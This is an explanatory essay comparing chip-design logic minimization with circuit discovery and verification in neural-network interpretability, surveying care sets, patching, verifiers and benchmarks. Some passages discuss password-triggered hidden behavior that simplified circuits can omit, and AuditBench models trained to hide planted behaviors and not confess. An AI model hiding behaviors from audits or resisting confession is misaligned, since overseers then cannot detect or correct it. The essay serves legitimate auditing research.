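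Hardware also has an exact specification in 0s and 1s, called the golden model. The full network can serve as the specification for a neural circuit, but someone still has to choose the tolerance for mismatch and the region where the match must hold. Neither choice has an obvious right answer, and on MNIST, varying them changed the size of a proven circuit from 12 parts to 28.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, and its result can depend on the order in which a computer adds them. Ladner and colleagues describe how two verifiers could give contradictory answers and both be counted as correct under the competition's earlier rules, which tolerated small violations. The 2026 rules are stricter, but cases very close to the boundary can still get either answer.

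Verifiers also make outright mistakes. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organizers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked, as SAT solvers can.

### Settling for statistics

Random testing can work for large models even if proofs cannot, because the number of tests needed does not depend on the model's size. Three million random inputs without a disagreement would show, with 95% confidence, that the circuit and the network disagree on at most about one input in a million. That many runs are feasible for many models. The developer only needs to be able to patch the weights, and does not have to assume the worst case for every small error.

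Even with such a guarantee, we still know little about the worst input. The neural circuits that matched the network on three MNIST images exceeded the tolerance on some nearby input in about 80% of cases. Random sampling could easily miss such inputs if they are rare.

Gross and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, keeping the mathematical argument but assuming that unexplained errors behave typically. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1 in the worst case. If they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the total will usually be around 0.1 or less. Such an estimate might remain useful over many layers where a worst-case bound would not. But it would be wrong whenever the errors had a common cause, which is the most important situation to rule out in a safety argument.

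*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a search returns the same neural circuit after a limited number of changes to its data set. The method repeats the search on randomly thinned versions of the data and makes no decision about parts that appear in only some of the results. The resulting neural circuits were smaller and worked better on unfamiliar data than those from ordinary searches. But the certificate doesn't show that the neural circuit matches the network, because a program that always returned the same wrong neural circuit could also get one.

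## Inputs that never occur: don't-care conditions in trained networks

When researchers test a neural circuit on one set of prompts, they put no requirement on what it does with any other input. In hardware terms, those other inputs are don't-cares, and researchers can use that freedom to find a smaller circuit. They mostly leave their don't-cares implicit in the choice of test data, whereas chip designers write them down before minimizing.

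### What a complete claim has to state

Hadad and colleagues proved that their neural circuits stayed within a set tolerance of the network on every image close to a few given ones. A claim about any neural circuit likewise needs a care set (the inputs on which the circuit must match the network), a tolerance, and the patching values for activations outside the circuit. For a language model, the care set is usually a list of prompts, and most studies limit only the average difference between the circuit and the network over that list.

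A circuit can match its model on average and still fail on some prompts in its care set. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published neural circuits differed most from their models. The circuits for indirect objects and Python docstrings failed to behave like the model even on ordinary inputs from the original task. The circuit for completing a range of years had no significant failures of this kind.

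The patching values create don't-cares inside the network. Suppose again that the output is "x or y", and that x and y always carry the same signal. If a researcher fixes y at 0, the output equals x, so x alone looks like a complete neural circuit. If y is fixed at 1 instead, the output is always 1, which is wrong whenever the signal is 0, so x alone fails. Patching with 0 therefore treats y = 1 as a don't-care. With a true observability don't-care, the output would be the same for either value of y.

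Replacing activations with zeros or averages can also put the network in a state that no input produces, in which case the test measures behavior that never occurs. In the traffic-sign network, Hadad and colleagues let activations outside the circuit take every value that nearby images can produce. Only 38% of the circuits found with zeros and 40.5% of those found with averages stayed within the tolerance. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a patching method, including the replacement values, the positions in the text, and whether to patch parts of the network or the connections between them. Two researchers who use the same prompts and tolerance can still make different claims if their patching methods differ.

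### Wider care sets and larger neural circuits

A neural circuit that stays within the tolerance on every input in a set also does so on any subset. The smallest circuit for the full set is therefore at least as large as the smallest circuit for any subset. For the not-all-equal function, the minimum is zero literals when the care set excludes both 000 and 111, three when it includes one of them, and six when it includes both.

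In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) widened the care set for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In the original sentences, only the giver's name occurs twice, and the accepted explanation is that the model suppresses the repeated name. They inserted the remark "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so that both names occur twice. The explanation predicts failure on these sentences, but the model still favored "Mary", typically by odds of about 8 to 1.

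The original neural circuit also favored "Mary", with a score 129% of the model's, and 259% when a further sentence mentioned Mary a third time. Nainani and colleagues traced this to patching. In the original sentences, the connections that would signal a second "Mary" had little effect, so the circuit left them out. In the new sentences, patching replaces those signals with averages. The heads that detect repetition then receive a signal only about John, so the circuit suppresses John every time. In the full model, some of these heads respond to both names.

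A second search, on the new sentences, kept all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit. It added ten connections for the second mention of Mary and ten more for the third, which brought the scores to 77% and 78% of the model's. Nainani and colleagues take the reuse of every head as a sign that the mechanism is more general than expected. It is, but the 110-connection version was too small to account for sentences with two repeated names.

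The narrowest possible care set is a single prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) found that a circuit with 1.3% of a model's connections could recover, on average, about 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice question. That is about 5,000 connections in the billion-parameter Llama model they used. The standard search did not find such small circuits, although a single prompt should never need a larger circuit than a whole set containing it. With 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, the search recovered about 65% of the performance on the whole set of indirect-object prompts but less than half on single prompts. Wu and Barez got better results by running the search on paraphrases of the prompt and keeping the circuit that worked best on the original.

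In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often a neural circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They varied the wording, complexity or subject of four standard tasks and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version about as well as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. One task lists objects and boxes, then asks what one of the boxes contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

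Adding data from a second task gives a circuit that covers both tasks but is not necessarily easier to understand. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all of its connections came from the two separate circuits: 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the box circuit. A circuit can therefore score high on a broad care set because it contains two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter for them and searching each group separately. This worked best on the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and on the others it was not consistently better than random grouping.

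### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The same problem affects other ways of simplifying a network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the signals that determine where the second layer attends by keeping only the directions in which those signals varied most. On bracket patterns from the training data, a model simplified to four directions made nearly the same predictions as the full model. On new patterns, the full model was still almost always right, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

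In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a single earlier bracket. The simplified model matched the full model on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate on nesting deeper than in training, so anyone studying it would instead have overestimated the original's accuracy.

They also trained models on Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap was in repeating a name from earlier in the code, where simplifying one head cut agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap. The models were small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time.

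One likely reason is that a simplification based on data keeps whatever varies most in that data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. When reduced to its two strongest directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. Friedman and colleagues compare this to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have revealed what these neurons do.

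A simplified network can also do better than the original on unfamiliar data, but that is not evidence that it explains the original. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, *Certified Circuits* reports 94% accuracy for its neural circuits and 7% for the full network. Each circuit's score counts only pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

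### Converting networks to logic

Hardware researchers have used don't-cares on neural networks more directly, to build chips that run them. In *NullaNet*, Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram (2018) trained networks whose hidden neurons output one of two values, which makes each neuron after the first layer a Boolean function. The truth table of a neuron with 100 inputs has about 10^30 rows. The researchers recorded only the rows that the training images produced, at most 60,000, and made the rest don't-cares. A minimizer then filled in the missing outputs, typically giving an unseen row the same output as similar rows that had occurred.

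They tested this on handwritten digits. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, they converted the second and third layers to logic, and accuracy rose from 96.89% to 97.01%. In a convolutional network, converting one layer lowered accuracy from 98.21% to 97.92%. Almost all of the truth table consisted of don't-care entries filled in by the minimizer, yet accuracy hardly changed on test images similar to the training images. The result doesn't show that accuracy would hold on other images. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) accordingly classes the method as approximate.

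*LogicNets* (2020) avoided the guesswork by giving each neuron only a few inputs with a few bits each. Each neuron's full truth table is then small enough to list, and the logic matches the trained network on every input. But the designer has to train such a network from the start.

Li, Fan and colleagues converted two ordinary pretrained models, including their attention, in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (November 2026). The models were DistilGPT2, with six blocks of layers, and BERT-base, with twelve, both trained further to sort tweets into four emotions. In the converted models, each piece of a word has one of a limited number of states. Attention heads select other pieces, in the main version by comparing small integer scores from lookup tables. Rules then assign the next state, for example "if head 8 selects a piece in state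 s and head 4 selects none in state t, move to state u". At the end, the conditions that hold at one position add integer votes for each emotion.

Both kinds of don't-care make the tables smaller. A table's care set contains the input combinations that occur when the program processes the training tweets. Li and colleagues call all other combinations satisfiability don't-cares, although in chip design that term refers to combinations that cannot occur, and these are only known not to have occurred in about 3,000 tweets. Observability don't-cares are distinctions that no later block uses. To find them, the program converts the blocks from last to first, so the logic that uses a block's output is already available when the program converts that block. The program then merges states that this logic treats almost identically.

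After each conversion, the remaining neural blocks train further to fit the new logic. Replacing a lower block can change which combinations reach the logic above it, and the program refits that logic at each step.

Errors in one block could cause worse errors in the next, so Li and colleagues prove a limit on the total. Let ε_m be the share of tweets on which block m, given the intended input, fails to produce the intended output in some respect that the next block uses. Let ε_L be the share on which the final vote is wrong although its input is as intended. Then

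share of wrong answers ≤ ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_L.

If no stage fails on a tweet, each one passes the intended signal to the next, and the answer is right. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one stage to fail, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the stages' failure rates. With six blocks and a final vote, each failing 3% of the time, at most 21% of answers would be wrong. This bound holds only for tweets like those used to measure the failure rates.

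### What 70% agreement means

The table gives the results on 1,421 test tweets, averaged over three runs for the converted versions. In the "learned rules" version, rules also decide what each attention head selects. The bag of words is a model that adds up a weight for each word piece, ignoring the order of the pieces.

| Model | DistilGPT2: accuracy | DistilGPT2: agreement with network | BERT: accuracy | BERT: agreement with network |
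|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Logic, integer scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Logic, learned rules | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

Li and colleagues exported the integer-score version of the logic as a hardware design, and it matched their software version in every state and every answer on the test tweets. Because both are forms of the same logic, their agreement is not evidence that either matches the neural network.

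As a replacement for the network, the logic would be much faster but less accurate. Li and colleagues estimate that a suitable chip would classify a tweet in one to two microseconds with the DistilGPT2 version of the logic, while the network took about a millisecond or more on a graphics processor. Accuracy drops by about eight percentage points.

It is much weaker as an explanation of the network. A perfect classifier would agree with DistilGPT2 on 74.7% of the tweets, because DistilGPT2 is right that often, even if the two worked in completely different ways. The 69.5% agreement may therefore mostly reflect that both models can do the task. The intermediate stages support this interpretation. With one to three blocks converted, the mixed model was slightly more accurate than the original DistilGPT2, at 75.2% to 75.7%, but agreed with it on only 82% to 91% of the tweets.

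Li and colleagues also fitted the logic only to training tweets that the network had classified correctly, which treats the network's errors as don't-cares rather than behavior to reproduce. In a single run with DistilGPT2, this gave slightly better agreement on new tweets than fitting to all the network's answers (69.2% compared with 67.9%). Ignoring errors is sensible if the logic is meant to replace the network, but an auditor usually wants to know why a model goes wrong.

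Some evidence suggests that the logic captured more than the task. On 2,000 tweets collected for other purposes, its agreement with DistilGPT2 fell to 62.1%, while that of the bag of words fell to 42.8%. For BERT, the figures were 59.1% and 46.3%. The logic therefore reproduces some of the networks' behavior that word weights miss, although its output differs from theirs on about four in ten of these tweets.

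Readers can trace any single answer through the logic. For "So exhausted I could cry" followed by a crying face, the strongest votes for sadness come from attention to the emoji, whose state depends on "cry" and "exhausted". This trace shows how the logic actually reached its answer, but testing whether DistilGPT2 used the same steps would require changing the corresponding signals in the original network. The logic version of the whole DistilGPT2 network has about 240,000 literals, too many for anyone to read.

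### The inputs an overseer cares about

A model might behave badly only when a prompt contains a certain password. If the care set consists of ordinary prompts, the parts that detect the password never affect an output, and a good minimizer will remove them. The simplified model will then match the original on every ordinary prompt but contain nothing that reveals the bad behavior. A better minimizer makes this omission more likely because it leaves fewer unnecessary parts.

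A developer who disables a neural circuit also needs to know what happens on inputs outside the care set. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. Removing the attention heads and MLP layers identified for one task lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing those identified for another task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied more within a task.

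More data cannot prove that an unseen combination is unreachable. A SAT solver can prove this for a chip, but for a language model the proof would have to cover every possible prompt, far more than the small neighborhoods of inputs that verifiers can handle. An attacker can also search for inputs that the developer's data left out.

It still helps to state the care set, because users can then judge whether a new input resembles the tested ones. *Certified Circuits* says that its guarantees hold relative to a specific data set and warns against reading them as a complete account of the model. Anyone who doubts the result can also add inputs and repeat the test, as Nainani and colleagues did, an option QCA researchers usually lack for an empty row.

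With explicit tables, a program running alongside the logic version of DistilGPT2 could also flag any tweet that produces a combination outside the care set and pass it to the original network or to a person. The usefulness of this safeguard would depend on how often harmless tweets produce such combinations.

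## Test suites for interpretability tools, 2023 to 2026

Rudell could evaluate Espresso because an exact program had found the minimum for 104 of the test functions. Nobody knows the correct neural circuit for any behavior of a real language model, so researchers have built networks whose workings they know in advance to test whether search methods can recover those workings. Other test suites use real models and measure other things, such as whether a tool helps an auditor find a hidden behavior.

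### Networks with a known circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. An operation that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. For example, one program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and then an attention head averages the marks.

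Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. The compiler also assigns operations to layers with a heuristic that is sometimes suboptimal, so a compiled model may not be the smallest one for its program.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 networks to each contain a given neural circuit. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs and one from a simplified account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. They first assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced that part's activations with those from a second input, made the same swap in the program, and penalized the network if its output differed from the program's. In an earlier version of this method, which stopped there, parts with no assigned step still influenced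 the output. They therefore also swapped activations in those parts and penalized any change in the output.

The weights of an InterpBench network are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy also changes more like an ordinary network's when ACDC deletes parts of it. But each network is tiny and runs only one algorithm. The known answer also depends on the patching method, because some parts outside the circuit affect the output when activations are replaced with zeros instead of activations from another input.

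On the suite's 16 main networks, ACDC was significantly better than three of its four rivals at ranking the circuit's edges above the others. The fourth, a variant of edge attribution patching that measures slopes at several points between the two prompts, did about as well as ACDC. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because training the networks to perfect agreement had left their slopes very small. Gupta and colleagues think a method that fails on the suite will not succeed on large models. The small slopes are a reason to doubt this, since a method could fail because of a quirk in the training that large models don't share.

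### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), moved the comparison to real language models, using GPT-2 small and three models from 2024 with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's color, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. The benchmark also includes one InterpBench network as a case with a known answer.

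A search method supplies neural circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's edges. The benchmark scores the faithfulness of each circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything patched, and m is the lead of the right answer over the answer to the corrupted prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same lead as the model. Plotting f against circuit size gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues compute two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

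The table gives CMD for some methods. For the InterpBench network, it gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it.

| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Llama-3.1, indirect objects | Llama-3.1, color questions | Llama-3.1, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
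| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Same, slopes at several points | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Same, whole heads and layers | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Measuring slopes at several points worked best on average. Exact patching did worse than random on the artificial network but very well on GPT-2, so averaging over real and artificial cases would have hidden both results. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered because it tests each edge separately and, being slow, was run on fewer prompts.

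Finding a small circuit barely improves a method's CMD score, because circuits with at most 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the range of sizes. Suppose one method matches the model with 0.1% of the edges, while another recovers none of the model's performance until it has 1%. Their distances differ by less than 0.01, although the second circuit is ten times larger. No one knows the best score a method could reach on a real model, either.

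CPR has a different weakness, because f can exceed 1. On indirect objects in Gemma-2, the leading baseline scored 3.20, so on average its circuits favored the right answer about three times as strongly as the model did. A circuit can do this by leaving out parts that make the right answer less likely. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a competing method, most of one rival method's lead in CPR comes from this overshoot.

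In a 2025 contest on the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding neural circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner and does not compare running times. One team averaged the scores that several methods gave each edge and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task with GPT-2, compared with 2.30 for the best baseline, exact patching. Both scores are well above 1, so the higher one may not indicate a better explanation.

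*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes another method, which discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts and replaces greedy selection with integer programming. Integer programming finds the best selection for the given edge scores, but the scores are estimates, so the circuit may not be optimal. The team used validation prompts to choose different settings for CPR and CMD. On the hidden test prompts, the method's CMD was at or near the best in most cases, but it was 0.45 on Llama's color questions, far worse than the baselines. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported the best CMD on three of Llama's five tasks, compared with the original baselines.

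A separate part of the benchmark tests features, which some researchers count to measure a circuit's size. It measures how often swapping the features said to represent a variable changes the model's answer as predicted. For the carried 1 in Llama's two-digit addition, the average success rate over layers was 54% for a method trained with knowledge of the variable, 47% for selected neurons and 38% for features from sparse autoencoders. So a circuit with few autoencoder features is not necessarily a better account than one with more neurons.

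### Comparing a neural circuit with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published neural circuits, two compiled by Tracr and four found in trained models. To test for minimality, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of that path's edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this to estimate how much removing an unnecessary edge typically changes the score. If removing one of the circuit's own edges changes the score no more than that, the edge is probably unnecessary.

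Both compiled circuits passed this test and two others, which check that the circuit performs as well as the model and that nothing relevant remains outside it. GPT-2 small's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for completing a range of years failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the year-range circuit without making either less faithful.

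Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Beating random circuits is therefore good evidence that a search found something real, but weak evidence that the circuit it found is small. The test can identify unnecessary edges one at a time, but it gives no lower bound on circuit size.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that comparisons between circuits also need care. They compared circuits from a dense model and a sparse model, both trained to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits seemed to share most of their attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance.

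### Planted behaviors and natural ones

A test suite can also score a tool by how much it helps someone investigate a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior.

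With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, without examining the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession.

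The success of interpretability tools depends heavily on how developers plant the behavior being tested. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, into models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely between methods and was often lower when the quirk had been mixed into the model's normal training. Results from models given a quirk in a separate final step may therefore be too optimistic.

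*Pando* (2026) uses 720 models, each trained to follow a random decision tree of depth one to four. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as using any tool that analyzed their internals.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviors that models already had instead of planting them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. They collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behavior. Three tools that describe a model's activations gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behavior,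 but almost never a statement that one led to the other.

### How the suites compare with those for hardware

| Suite | Known answer or bound | Graded by difficulty | Real and artificial cases | Public results | Protection against overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | Known circuit, not proven smallest | No | Artificial only | Yes; one network is also in MIB | Little, since the answers are public |
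| MIB | Only for the InterpBench network | Only the science questions | Reported apart | Open leaderboards | Hidden prompts, but familiar tasks |
| Shi and colleagues | Only for the compiled circuits | By size of the random circuits | Reported apart | Results and software | No hidden cases |
| AuditBench | Planted behavior | By training method | Artificial only | Results and models | Weak |
| Pando | Decision tree | By depth of tree | Artificial only | Results and models | New trees can be drawn at random |
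| Karvonen and colleagues | Measured effect of each edit; best possible score unknown | No | Natural only | Results and data | New conversations can be added |

None of these suites provides a lower bound on circuit size in a real language model. MIB is most like the EPFL suite, since both publish the best results so far but provide no way to tell how much those results could be improved. InterpBench is more like the LEKU circuits, where each problem has a known answer that may not be the smallest.

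Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on twelve of the 56 models, and the published results include at least some of those twelve. On one of them, a model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16. Karvonen and colleagues also tuned their tools, and let Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings overnight. Overfitting would have made these tools look better, so it cannot explain why they gave no benefit.

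AI agents may have memorized published explanations of famous circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) therefore tests agents' explanations on 84 InterpBench networks with 163 labeled parts, which the agents are less likely to have memorized. Other test suites still cover a narrow range of tasks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for models with billions of parameters, attributes this to the effort of making matched pairs of intact and corrupted prompts, and offers templates for making them from ordinary question sets.

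### What a smaller circuit is worth

Chip designers count product terms because each one takes up silicon. Interpretability researchers use a neural circuit's size as a proxy for how hard the circuit is for a person to understand, but they have no agreed way to convert one into the other. In MIB, one attention head adds as much to a circuit's size as all its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably why methods that select whole heads and layers did badly, so the ranking depends partly on how they chose to measure size.

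There is little evidence that smaller circuits help people. Feldman found that people learn short formulas more easily, but he studied simple concepts, not networks. Gao and colleagues used a small neural circuit to predict that their model would close too few brackets on long lists. This is one success, and without a larger circuit for comparison, it cannot show that size made the difference. Karvonen and colleagues used AI agents as predictors and did not vary the length of the explanations.

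Audits and prediction tests ignore an explanation's size and score how well its user performs a task. A large explanation lowers the score only if it hinders the user. But the score also depends on the user's skill. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered a simpler text-completion tool, the agent never used it, so a poor result may reflect the agent more than the tool.

Prediction tests have another limit, because anyone who can edit a prompt can run it and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching because it would similarly come close to running the experiment, so their result is not direct evidence about neural circuits found by patching. They used questions with checkable answers as a substitute for questions without them, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. Developers have little reason to trust a tool on the uncheckable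 questions if it fails on the checkable ones.
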